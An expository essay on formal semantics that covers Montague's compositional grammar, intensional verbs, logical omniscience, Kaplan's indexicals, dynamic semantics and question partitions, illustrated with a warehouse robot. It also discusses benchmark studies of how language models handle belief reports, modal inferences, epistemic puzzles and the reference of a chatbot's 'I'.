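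This construction also handles idioms. The table for "high" has one row for "wall" and another for "seas", so we can give "high seas" any meaning we like. We could even start with the meanings of letters instead of words. Zadrozny concluded that the usual definition of compositionality is formally vacuous.

Requiring that speakers be able to compute the meaning of the whole from the parts doesn't strengthen the principle enough, because Zadrozny showed that if the original assignment is computable, so is the new one. But his construction doesn't explain how people understand new sentences, because the table for "heavy" already contains an entry for every expression that can follow it. A speaker who had learned the whole table would have no new phrases beginning with "heavy" left to work out.

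Zadrozny's own remedy was to restrict the functions that may combine meanings. As an example, he compared two grammars for decimal numerals. One adds each new digit on the right, so the value of a numeral of any length is ten times the value of the earlier digits plus the new digit, as in 37 = 10 × 3 + 7. The other adds each new digit on the left, and he proved that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right value for every numeral.

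Leading zeros show why. "7" and "07" both stand for seven, but putting "3" in front of them gives 37 and 307. No function can get both results from the numbers three and seven. Zadrozny's general construction avoids the problem by giving "7" and "07" different meanings. A more sensible solution is to let the meaning of a numeral include its length as well as its value. If a numeral has value n and length k, putting the digit d in front of it gives the value d × 10ᵏ + n and the length k + 1. This semantics is compositional, but only because we have changed what a numeral means. If we had independent reasons to insist that a numeral means just a number, we would have to give up either the grammar or compositionality.

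Szabó (2008) likewise argues, in general terms, that the principle is empty only if we ignore all constraints on syntax and on the meanings of words. Theo Janssen's 1983 proof replaces the syntactic operations, while Zadrozny's replaces the meanings. We cannot do either in the warehouse fragment. "Box" has to stand for the boxes, "every" has to contribute the same function wherever it occurs, and the grammar has to build "every heavy box" as a phrase. Under these constraints, it is an achievement if one small set of rules gives the right truth conditions for all the sentences. Zadrozny later proposed, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle, which would exclude huge tables when a short rule is available.

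The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds four attitudes to compositionality among semanticists:

- It is a basic principle of method, and every proposal should obey it. Janssen and Pauline Jacobson take this view.
- It is a good method, but other methods are acceptable too, including ones that rely on an intermediate level of representation.
- It is an ideal that a proposal may fall short of.
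- It is an empirical question whether natural languages are compositional.

The triviality proofs barely weaken the first attitude, since a rule of method can be useful even if it can always be followed. They matter most for the fourth, because an empirical claim must rule something out. Its supporters must first say which meanings and syntax they accept on other grounds. They also need better evidence than the fact that people who understand "the kitten sleeps" can understand "the puppy sleeps". Compositionality would explain this ability, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that such observations do not entail it.

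### What later work kept and dropped

Semanticists still use types, lambda terms and Montague's treatment of noun phrases, but few of them use his grammar. In their influential 1998 textbook, Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer use types to determine how most meanings combine. When an expression of type (σ,τ) is next to one of type σ, the first applies to the second. "Every" and "heavy box" can combine in only one way, so that construction needs no semantic rule of its own. Heim and Kratzer apply this method to a level of syntax called Logical Form, where "a box" can move to the front of its sentence and leave a variable behind, an operation descended from Montague's quantifying-in.

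Categorial grammars also encode most of the syntax in the words' categories. An expression of category A/B combines with a B on its right to form an A. If N is the category of nouns and NP that of noun phrases, "every" has the category NP/N, so it combines with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. Montague used similar labels, but many of his rules did more than put expressions side by side, so his syntax was not a categorial grammar in this strict sense.

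He also gave every member of a category the most complicated type that any of them needed, a strategy that Partee called "generalizing to the worst case". Later theorists usually start with the simplest type for each word and shift it when necessary. Many have replaced his special logic for intensions with one that has explicit variables for worlds. *On PTQ* notes that some of the most influential later work, including Heim and Kratzer's, no longer defines truth across a whole class of models. That work states meanings directly in terms of people and other concrete things, so it avoids Lepore's complaint about truth in a model.

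Complete fragments have also become rare. Most semanticists now study one phenomenon at a time and spell out only the semantic side of their rules. Partee and Jacobson have criticized this. Two analyses may each work for their own examples while giving the same word incompatible types, and nobody will notice until someone tries to combine them in one grammar. A program that calculates what a robot's sentences mean needs such a combined grammar.

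## Handling verbs such as "seeks", "rises" and "believes"

The derivations so far combined extensions, one world at a time. This method fails for "The robot seeks a damaged box". Suppose that no box in the warehouse is damaged, and that robot r1 is going along the shelves checking every box for dents. The sentence is true. But if "seeks" worked like "scanned", the sentence would become

∃y[damaged(y) ∧ box(y) ∧ seeks(r1, y)],

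which is false, because it requires a damaged box.

No term for "seeks" is adequate if it works only on the extension of the verb's object. When nothing is a damaged box, the extension of "a damaged box" is the function that returns false for every property. "A unicorn" has the same extension, since there are no unicorns. So any function that takes only the extension of the object must give "The robot seeks a damaged box" and "The robot seeks a unicorn" the same truth value, even though the robot is looking for a damaged box and not for a unicorn. The two phrases differ in intension, because some worlds contain damaged boxes and no unicorns.

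*On PTQ* gives "because" as another example of a word that causes this problem. The truth values of A and B are enough to compute the truth value of "A and B", but not that of "A because B". Montague's general principle, which he credited to Frege, was that the extension of a whole expression depends on the extensions of most of its parts, and on the intensions of the parts in positions like these.

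### Intensions as arguments

Montague's intensional logic has a type (s,σ) for every type σ. Something of type (s,σ) is a function that takes a point and returns a thing of type σ, where a point is a pair of a world and a time. Propositions have the type (s,t), and the individual concepts that Carnap described have the type (s,e). Two operators connect extensions and intensions:

- ^α stands for the intension of α.
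- ˇα stands for the value, at the current point, of the intension that α stands for.

In w1, for example, "the unsealed box" stands for box c. Putting ^ in front gives the phrase's intension, and putting ˇ in front of that gives box c again, so ˇ^α = α.

"Seeks" can now take the intension of its object. Leaving out some further layers of intensions in Montague's own version, the sentence becomes

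seeks(r1, ^λQ∃y[damaged(y) ∧ box(y) ∧ Q(y)]).

This formula relates the robot to a function and does not entail that anything is damaged. Philosophers call it the *de dicto* reading. The *de re* reading comes from quantifying-in, which starts with "The robot seeks it₁" and adds "a damaged box" last:

∃y[damaged(y) ∧ box(y) ∧ seeks(r1, ^λQ[Q(y)])].

This reading is true if, for example, a forklift has crushed box b and the robot has orders to fetch that box. It does entail that there is a damaged box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional approach treated the whole sentence as the source of the difficulty, and Montague's new idea was to locate it in the object position of "seek".

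"Finds" occurs in the same grammatical position, so Montague gave it the same type. On its own, this would be a mistake. "The robot finds a damaged box" would no longer entail that there is one. He corrected it with a meaning postulate, a condition that excludes models in which a word behaves in ways its meaning rules out. (Excluding the models that put box c among both the heavy and the light things was a simple case.) The postulate for "finds" requires a relation finds* between individuals such that, at every point and for every x and T,

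finds(x, T) ↔ ˇT(λy[finds*(x, y)]).

If T is the intension of "a damaged box", ˇ cancels ^, and the right side simplifies to ∃y[damaged(y) ∧ box(y) ∧ finds*(x, y)]. "Seeks" has no postulate of this kind, but a different postulate links it to "tries to find".

Montague's paper has nine such postulate schemas, but they still permit many odd models. *On PTQ* points out that some of the permitted models contain only one individual, so that "Some man is not Bill" is false at every point. Another postulate can exclude these models, but there seems to be no systematic way to exclude all the odd ones. Today semanticists usually write the simpler relation directly into the meaning of "finds". They keep postulates for structural matters, such as the order of times, and for relations between words.

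### Why ninety does not rise

Suppose the warehouse thermometer shows ninety degrees, and it is getting hotter. Then "The temperature is ninety and the temperature rises" is true. If "the temperature" and "ninety" both stand for the number 90, we should be able to replace one with the other and conclude that ninety rises. Barbara Partee suggested this puzzle to Montague.

His solution was to let "rises" apply to individual concepts, while "is" compares only their current values. The concept of the temperature is a function that may return different numbers at different times. "Ninety" appears on the same list of basic terms as "John" and "Hamburg", as Zimmermann (2007), in *Montague PTQ*, shows, and a postulate makes each such term stand for the same thing at every point. A countermodel to the inference needs only one world and two times:

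| Expression | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the temperature | a | b |
| ninety | a | a |

Suppose the temperature concept has the value 90 at time 1 and 91 at time 2, while the concept of ninety has the value 90 at both times. Suppose also that "rises" applies at time 1 to concepts whose value is higher at time 2. At time 1, "The temperature is ninety" is true because both concepts have the value 90, and "The temperature rises" is true because the temperature goes from 90 to 91. "Ninety rises" is false because the value of that concept stays at 90. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026), in *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, used a proof assistant to check that a countermodel like this one satisfies Montague's meaning postulates.

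The solution complicates the rest of the grammar. Because Montague treated nouns uniformly and "temperature" applies to concepts, "box" had to apply to concepts too. He then needed a postulate restricting nouns other than "temperature" and "price" to constant concepts.

Daniel Gallin showed in 1975 that ordinary variables for points can do the work of ^ and ˇ. In his version, ^α becomes λi[α], and ˇα becomes α(i). The two premises of the puzzle are

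temp(i) = 90 and rises(i, λj[temp(j)]),

and the unwanted conclusion is rises(i, λj[90]). The first premise equates temp and 90 only at i, but the function λj[temp(j)] covers every point j, so the replacement is not legitimate. Gallin's notation makes the reason visible.

### Sentences that share a proposition

"Believes" takes a proposition, so "The robot believes that every heavy box is sealed" relates the robot to the set {w2, w3, w4}. This causes a problem when two sentences express the same proposition. Box b is heavy and sealed in all four warehouse worlds, so "Some heavy box is sealed" is true in all of them, as is "b is b". An agent who believes that b is b would therefore believe that some heavy box is sealed, without looking at any box.

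We can repair this case by adding a world in which box b is open and the other boxes are light. "Some heavy box is sealed" is false there, and "b is b" is still true. But no extra world can separate "Every heavy box is sealed" from "No unsealed box is heavy", because both are false in exactly the worlds that contain a heavy, unsealed box. Logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition however many worlds we add, so all logical truths express the same proposition.

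How far the damage spreads depends on what else we assume about belief. Montague treated "believes" as an arbitrary relation between individuals and propositions, so his theory allows an agent to believe A without believing everything that A entails. It only forbids treating equivalent sentences differently. But suppose we add that anyone who believes a conjunction believes both of its parts. Then:

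1. If A entails B, A is equivalent to A ∧ B.
2. An agent who believes A therefore believes A ∧ B, because this is the same proposition.
3. So the agent believes B.

The clause for □ gives this result immediately, and it also makes the agent believe every truth of logic. This is the problem of logical omniscience, which Jaakko Hintikka identified in 1962. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that the problem takes several forms, since the operator for knowledge may also be closed under equivalence, conjunction or disjunction. It describes solving the problem as balancing idealization against the abilities of the agents one wants to model.

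For a robot, the gap between the two can be very large. Suppose its memory contains the correct dimensions of forty boxes and a truck. The boxes fit in the truck either in every world with those dimensions or in none of them, so the robot already believes the right answer. But a dispatcher who asks whether the boxes will fit may wait hours while the program tries arrangements.

### Four repairs and their costs

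**Structured propositions.** Carnap suggested in 1947, and Lewis in 1970, that the meaning of a sentence should include the meanings of its parts. The proposition then resembles a tree whose leaves are the intensions of the words. "Green grass is green" and "White snow is white" have different trees, although both are true in every world. Our two sentences about heavy boxes also have different trees. We can still use a tree to calculate the worlds in which its sentence is true, so entailment works as before.

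However, words with the same intension are still a problem. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species, so on this view John believes that Phil is a woodchuck if he believes that Phil is a groundhog, even if he has never connected the two words. One might build the trees from concepts instead. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes propositions composed of concepts as one standard view, and holds that people will need to attribute attitudes to propositions to understand AI systems in representational terms. But to build trees from concepts, we need to know when two concepts are the same. The trees can also be too fine-grained. "Box a is light and box b is heavy" has a different tree from the same sentence with its halves swapped, and it's hard to imagine a robot believing only one of them.

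**Impossible worlds.** We could instead add points at which the laws of logic fail, and count them when we evaluate "believes" but not when we define entailment. If "Every heavy box is sealed" is true and "No unsealed box is heavy" is false at such a point, an agent can believe the first sentence without believing the second. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" can also apply to different things at such a point.

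It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If any collection of sentences may be true at one, then for any two sentences there is a world where one is true and the other isn't, and the theory makes no predictions about belief. Tarski's clauses don't apply at impossible worlds either, so someone has to stipulate which compound sentences are true there. The natural compromise of admitting only worlds closed under every easy step of reasoning would still leave them closed under a thousand such steps in a row, which can be enough to prove a hard theorem.

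**Awareness models.** In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave each agent, at each world, a set of sentences it is aware of. An agent explicitly believes A if □A is true and A belongs to the set. A robot whose set lacks "No unsealed box is heavy" doesn't explicitly believe that sentence, whatever else it believes.

The awareness set helps less than it seems to. If the robot explicitly believes A and "If A then B", and it is aware of B, it also explicitly believes B. So if awareness just means having considered a sentence, a robot that has considered whether the forty boxes will fit still believes the right answer at once. A designer can avoid this by limiting the set to sentences that the robot's program can settle within, say, one second. This version is probably the most useful for engineering, but the program then determines what the robot believes, and the logic only records the result.

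Chris Fox and Shalom Lappin take propositions as basic objects with an entailment relation between them. Two propositions can entail each other and still be different, so an agent can believe one and not the other. The theory can therefore draw distinctions as fine as anyone wants, including between synonyms. The drawback is that it needs axioms to specify which propositions entail which, whereas if propositions are sets of worlds, A entails B when A is a subset of B. We can also no longer use mutual entailment to determine whether two sentences express the same proposition.

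### Stalnaker's defence of sets of worlds

Robert Stalnaker thinks we should keep the coarse propositions. In *Inquiry* (1984) he argued that we attribute beliefs to explain what agents do, and that what they do depends on which possibilities they treat as open. Someone who believes that every heavy box is sealed has ruled out the same possibilities as someone who believes that no unsealed box is heavy, so the difference in wording shouldn't affect how they handle the boxes.

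People sometimes accept one of two equivalent sentences and reject the other. Stalnaker's first explanation is that they don't know which proposition one of the sentences expresses. On this account, a student who doubts a theorem doubts that its words express a necessary truth. But the student may know what every word means and how the grammar combines them. These facts entail that the sentence expresses a necessary truth, so an agent who believes all the consequences of its beliefs would believe that too.

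He therefore added that an agent can have several separate belief states, each closed under entailment, without combining them. Part of reasoning is combining them. This describes many machines well. Suppose a database is sorted by box, so that it returns the shelf for box c at once but needs a full search to find which box is on shelf 9. Both answers are in the same table, but only the first is readily available. I think the defence works for failures of this kind, where information is in one place and the machine needs it in another. It works less well for the truck, because all the relevant numbers can be in a single state and the answer may still take hours to compute.

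### How language models treat other people's beliefs

We can ask whether a language model handles "believes" correctly when it describes someone else, and whether its own answers fit the description of an agent with a set of accessible worlds. Recent experiments bear on both questions.

A simple test for the first question is to write "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer should be yes, whether or not X is true. Axiom T fails for belief, so the actual world need not be among the worlds that matter, which are those compatible with what the user believes. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions, including some of this kind. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief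 than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. For third-person beliefs, such as "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6%.

The small drop for Mary suggests that these language models could separate belief from truth, and that something about the first-person question lowered their accuracy. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open-weight language models on the first-person task with 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

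They then added an instruction about fact-checking. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" together, accuracy on false statements changed as follows:

| Instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| none | 48.3% |
| must check the facts | 37.2% |
| must not check the facts | 80.7% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the errors, so the main problem was that the language models were answering a different question, whether X is true. Their written reasoning fits this explanation. When they checked the facts in it, they were right about false statements 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. But even with the best instruction they failed on about one false statement in five, and none of the ten models tested is among the strongest now available.

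### How they reason with "must", "might" and "probably"

The second question concerns the language model's own judgments. In 2024 Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 language models on 20 patterns of inference with conditionals, "might" and "must". According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), all 29 models committed basic fallacies. GPT-4, the strongest, accepted one form of inference with "must" and rejected the corresponding form with "might". This is inconsistent because "It is not the case that box c must be sealed" and "Box c might be unsealed" are equivalent by the duality of □ and ◇.

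Hasan and colleagues extended the work to "probably". They wrote 14,320 questions on 13 patterns of inference, such as whether "Savir might be at the party" follows from "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They asked about each pattern in several ways, some with a negation that reverses the correct answer. To expose language models that prefer "yes" or "no", they scored each one by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" was correct and one for questions where "no" was. Guessing at random would give 50%. Only nine of 29 language models did better, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%.

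The language models are better at modal logic than these scores suggest. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time, for valid and invalid inferences alike. Its score fell because of questions like "Does it not follow that …?" People often ask such questions to invite agreement, so "yes" can be a sensible answer even where the benchmark counts it as wrong. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid" and 52.3% with the unambiguous "incorrect" or "invalid", which is still poor. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores mostly reflect immediate answers.

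Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five language models on inferences about obligation and matching ones about certainty. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly judged 84% of the basic inferences about obligation and 94% of those about certainty. Most of the five models had trouble with the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" (the axiom □A → ◇A), yet they tended to accept its contrapositive, that what is not permitted is not obligatory. The wording again explains some of this. Given the premise that you must take care of your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so, as I would have, on the grounds that these words imply an option.

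Puzzles about knowledge avoid this problem, because a program can calculate the right answer from the possible worlds. In the best known, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben, and only Ann is muddy. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which eliminates the world where both are clean. Ann sees that Ben is clean, so she knows that she is muddy. Ben can't yet tell whether he is. But once Ann says that she knows, he can eliminate the world where both are muddy, because in that world she would not have known.

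Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, wrote 1,400 puzzles of this kind with ten agents each. In half of them, everyone sees everyone else, which is the standard arrangement. In the other half, a random table determined who could see whom. They told the puzzles in familiar settings and in new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to learn who has reached a final. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for the answers "yes" and "no" and has a maximum of 1.

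| Language model | Standard, familiar | Standard, new | Random, familiar | Random, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference in the standard puzzles, but changing who could see whom made a large difference. A short formula gives the answer for the standard arrangement, while the others require keeping track of possible worlds. There are few of these, because the random puzzles all began with the announcement that at least eight of the ten agents had the property in question, which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 possibilities. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the language models were matching the puzzles to a familiar pattern. All four are from 2025, so the scores may well be out of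 date, though the method is still current.

### Believing a sentence that no ideal agent could believe

The idealization also makes a correct prediction about the sentence "Box c is sealed, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since a box can be sealed without the speaker believing it, but it sounds absurd, as G. E. Moore noticed of similar sentences in 1942. Write p for "Box c is sealed" and Bp for "I believe that p", and suppose that an agent believes p ∧ ¬Bp.

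1. The agent believes both parts, so Bp and B¬Bp.
2. By axiom 4, Bp implies BBp.
3. The agent therefore believes Bp and also believes ¬Bp, which no consistent agent does.

So an ideal agent can't believe the sentence, even at a world where it is true.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences, built from 200 propositions. The models generally found them less acceptable than ordinary sentences and more acceptable than contradictions, as people do. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by 53 points if the speaker was only reading p aloud from a worksheet, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording.

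However, the researchers also asked each language model what a speaker could say in various states of belief, and separately what state of belief a speaker must be in to say each thing. The two sets of answers didn't match. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in their reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. Good judgments about "believe" are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons from what the speaker believes.

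### Using the idealization for machines

If a language model answers "yes" to one sentence and "no" to an equivalent one, no set of accessible worlds can represent both answers as its beliefs. The two sentences express the same proposition, which is either true in every accessible world or not. Inconsistent answers about "must" and "might" therefore count against treating the language model as a single ideal believer, unless the wording was ambiguous.

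Stalnaker's separate belief states could explain inconsistent answers, since we can assign a different state to each prompt. But if we postulate a state only to explain one answer, we can't use it to predict the next. The idea would be worth using if a language model's answers stayed consistent over many questions on one topic, or within one conversation, and became inconsistent only across topics or conversations. None of these experiments was designed to test for that pattern.

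Treating the consequences as commitments is often safer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the term "epistemic obligations" for the propositions that a speaker cannot coherently deny after asserting p. A language model that has named Paris as the capital of France is obliged to answer "France" if someone asks whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela. This gives a standard for judging the model's answers without assuming that the model has worked out the consequences or believes anything. A program can check some of the answers, as the puzzle solver did.

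A dispatcher who acts on a robot's report needs to know what the report entails, whether or not the robot drew those conclusions itself. Sets of worlds are enough for that. But they don't distinguish between sentences that are true in the same worlds, so they can't predict whether a robot that has reported "Every heavy box is sealed" will answer no when the dispatcher asks, "Is any unsealed box heavy?"

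## Covering context, conversation and utterances that are not statements

The account so far gives meanings only to statements, and each statement has the same truth conditions whoever produces it. People and machines also ask questions and give orders, and they use words such as "I", "here" and "it", which refer to different things on different occasions. To cover these, a formal account has to describe utterances as well as sentences.

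### Context and world as separate arguments

"I am next to box c" is true on robot r1's screen if r1 is next to box c, and on r2's screen if r2 is. Montague first handled words like "I" by adding the speaker and other features of the occasion to the world and time at which he evaluated a sentence. In "Universal Grammar" he separated the context of use from the possible world. A meaning there is a function of both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The context determines which proposition the sentence expresses, and the world determines whether that proposition is true.

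Kaplan (1978), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, showed what goes wrong without this separation. Suppose we evaluate "I am here now" at lists that each contain a world, a person, a place and a time. The sentence is false at most lists, because most pair a person with a place where that person is not, yet nobody can utter it falsely. If we kept only the lists in which the person is at the place at that time, the sentence would be true at all of them. But "necessarily" would mean "at every list", so "Necessarily, I am here now" would also be true. That is wrong, since a robot in aisle 3 could have been at its charger.

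Kaplan's solution distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence in a context is the proposition it expresses there. Its character is the rule that determines its content in each context, and competent speakers know this rule. The character of "I" selects the agent of the context, and the resulting content refers to that agent in every possible world.

If r1 displays "I am here now" in aisle 3 at noon, the content is that r1 is in aisle 3 at noon. A sentence is true in a context if its content is true at the world and time of that context. The agent of a context is always at the place of that context, so "I am here now" is true in every context. "Necessarily" keeps the context fixed and changes only the world, so "Necessarily, I am here now" is false. A sentence can therefore be true by its meaning alone and still express a proposition that could have been false.

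Kaplan's contexts do not have to contain an utterance. He wanted to evaluate an argument's premises and conclusion in a single context, and nobody can utter several sentences at once. His logic therefore takes the agent of each context as given. This rarely causes trouble with a human speaker, but with a chatbot the main problem is identifying the agent, and Kaplan's logic provides no way to do that.

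### What "I" refers to when a chatbot uses it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether box c is sealed, and it replies, "I am sure that it is." The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) lists several candidates for the speaker, including the trained network, the computing process running it, and the part of that process that serves one conversation.

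Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for rejecting the other candidates. A trained network is an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation but behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A piece of hardware may process only one step of a conversation before a computer in another state takes over, and it may serve many users at once. A virtual instance, the network as it runs on one conversation wherever the hardware is, avoids both problems. But a service can switch to a different network partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a thread, a series of instances that each receive the conversation so far from the one before.

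Another candidate is the character that the network portrays, such as a helpful assistant. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such characters are real and have mental states. They locate a character in the interaction between the user and the language model, so the character can survive a change of network.

We also take "sure" to mean having a firm quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition, by which a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. This is deliberately undemanding, and Chalmers notes that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs. Suppose that the chatbot defends its answer when the user objects, while the same network expresses doubt about box c in other conversations.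 The conversation could then continue in two ways. In one, the service switches to another network, which also expresses doubt elsewhere but keeps up the same character here. In the other, the network stays the same and the user asks it to play a nervous inspector.

| "I" refers to | "I am sure" | "I was sure a minute ago" (new network) | "I have never been sure" (new character) |
|---|---|---|---|
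| the trained network | false | false | true |
| a virtual instance | true | false | false |
| a thread | true | true | false |
| the portrayed character | true | true | true |

No two rows are the same, so an account of the chatbot's English is incomplete until it specifies the speaker.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no speaker persists through the conversation. He argues that the steps are separate events, possibly in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, and that only a written record connects them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes on internal states. For each word or piece of a word, it stores numerical vectors that it uses to produce later words. They let the language model Qwen 3 32B drift into claiming to be conscious, then altered those stored vectors without changing the text. When they asked each version ten times who it was, the unaltered one always answered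 "ghost in the machine" and the altered one always answered "language model".

The experiment shows that the stored states affect what the chatbot says about itself. But without such tampering, the text and the network together determine those states, so Birch could reply that the states add no further connection. Beckmann and Butlin think the internal connections favour virtual instances over threads. They also propose two views on which a mind belongs to a persona, either within one conversation or across all conversations where that persona is active.

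Shanahan doubts that we have to choose one referent for "I". If a chatbot says, "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because any training on it happens later. If a user complains about a remark from another window and the chatbot replies, "I never said that", "I" must refer to something confined to this conversation. This flexibility suits ordinary talk, but it means we can't infer from the two sentences that one thing is still learning and never made the remark, since what "I" refers to may have changed between them.

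Asking the chatbot what it means by "I" is unlikely to settle what the word refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training language models on five accounts of what their "I" refers to, including the network's weights, a single instance and the whole family of related models. If developers can train a model to give a particular answer, that answer is weak evidence of what "I" refers to.

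In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) makes a similar point about self-reports in general. A self-report is evidence only if "I" refers to the system that produces it and the report depends on the state it describes. Šekrst traced such statements through the training of small language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A tuned model asked to write its own diary described a typical human day. Removing the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question. Larger chatbots may describe themselves more consistently, but the two conditions still apply to them. If training would have produced the words "I am sure" whatever the thread's state, they could be true of the thread and still be no evidence of that state.

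### Pronouns that reach back to an earlier sentence

"A box fell. It was heavy" causes a different problem. The first sentence becomes ∃x(box(x) ∧ fell(x)) and the second becomes heavy(x). Joining them gives

∃x(box(x) ∧ fell(x)) ∧ heavy(x).

The last x is outside the scope of ∃, so its value depends on the assignment, which may map it to a box that never fell. We could move the closing bracket to the end, but then we would have to revise the first sentence's formula every time someone added another sentence about the box.

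Replacing truth values with propositions doesn't help either, because interpreting a pronoun can require information that the proposition doesn't contain. "Exactly one of the three boxes is unsealed" and "Exactly two of the three boxes are sealed" are true in the same worlds. Someone can continue the first with "It is heavy", meaning the unsealed box, but the same continuation is odd after the second.

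Hans Kamp's discourse representation theory (1981) builds one structure for the whole conversation. "A box fell" adds a discourse referent x, a kind of placeholder, with the conditions box(x) and fell(x). "It was heavy" adds heavy(x) to the same structure. The conversation so far is true if we can assign objects to the referents so that all the conditions hold. "No box fell" puts its referent in a substructure, where pronouns in later sentences cannot refer to it, which explains why "It was heavy" would be an odd next sentence.

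Kamp's structures are an essential step between the words and the truth conditions, whereas Montague's formulas were dispensable. Dynamic semantics dispenses with the structures by changing what a meaning is. In Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's dynamic predicate logic (1991), a formula relates the assignments before it to the assignments after it. If we add worlds, a context becomes a set of pairs, each with a world and an assignment, and a sentence changes one context into another:

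1. ∃x replaces each pair with all the pairs that have the same world and differ at most in the object assigned to x.
2. An atomic formula such as heavy(x) keeps the pairs that satisfy it and removes the others.
3. F ∧ G applies F first and then applies G to the result.

Suppose boxes a and c fell in all four warehouse worlds and box b did not. Box a is light in every world, and box c is heavy only in w1 and w2.

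| World | Values of x after "A box fell" | Values of x after "It was heavy" |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | a, c | c |
| w2 | a, c | c |
| w3 | a, c | none |
| w4 | a, c | none |

The first sentence leaves eight pairs and the second leaves two. The listener can now rule out w3 and w4, and "it" can only refer to box c. If someone next says, "It was sealed", only w2 remains.

Familiar laws of logic can fail in such a system. F ∧ G may differ from G ∧ F, because a pronoun in F can refer to a box introduced only in G if G comes first, but not if F does. While checking dynamic predicate logic with a proof assistant, Chatzikyriakidis and Talman found a counterexample to the published claim that "F or F" is equivalent to F. If F is "A box fell", "F or F" checks that some box fell but discards the value of x, so a later "it" can't refer to the box.

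They also compare two ways of interpreting "The king did not eat lunch" for a listener who has not yet heard of a king. The listener can add a king to the main context or only inside the negation. If there is a king, the context can be true either way, but only the first way allows the next sentence to begin with "he", referring to the king.

These theories often allow a pronoun to refer to any of several objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him." Here "him" is Stanley if the two sentences describe similar events, but Phil if Liz poked someone because of the tickling. Some theorists treat the connection between the sentences as part of the grammar, and critics answer that a hearer still has to work out which connection the speaker meant. A robot that reads "Box b hit box c. It is damaged" also has to work out the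 intended connection before it knows which box to repair.

### Questions and orders

"Is box c sealed?" is neither true nor false, but we can describe it in terms of its answers. Charles Hamblin in 1973 and Lauri Karttunen in 1977 analysed a question as a set of propositions that its answers express. Groenendijk and Stokhof instead treated a question as a division of the possible worlds into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. For this question, both methods give {w2, w4} for "yes" and {w1, w3} for "no".

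The question "Which boxes are heavy?" shows the difference. One possible answer is "Box b is heavy", which is true in all four worlds and so doesn't tell the dispatcher anything. The partition groups two worlds together only if exactly the same boxes are heavy in both. This gives {w1, w2}, where b and c are heavy, and {w3, w4}, where only b is. A complete answer has to say whether box c is heavy.

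Partitions also show when a machine can answer a question. "Is every heavy box sealed?" divides the worlds into {w2, w3, w4} and {w1}. The robot that weighs box c but cannot see its seal can answer completely if all the worlds it cannot rule out are in one group. In w3, the remaining worlds are w3 and w4, so it can answer "yes". In w2, they are w1 and w2, so it should reply that it doesn't know, even though every heavy box is sealed in w2.

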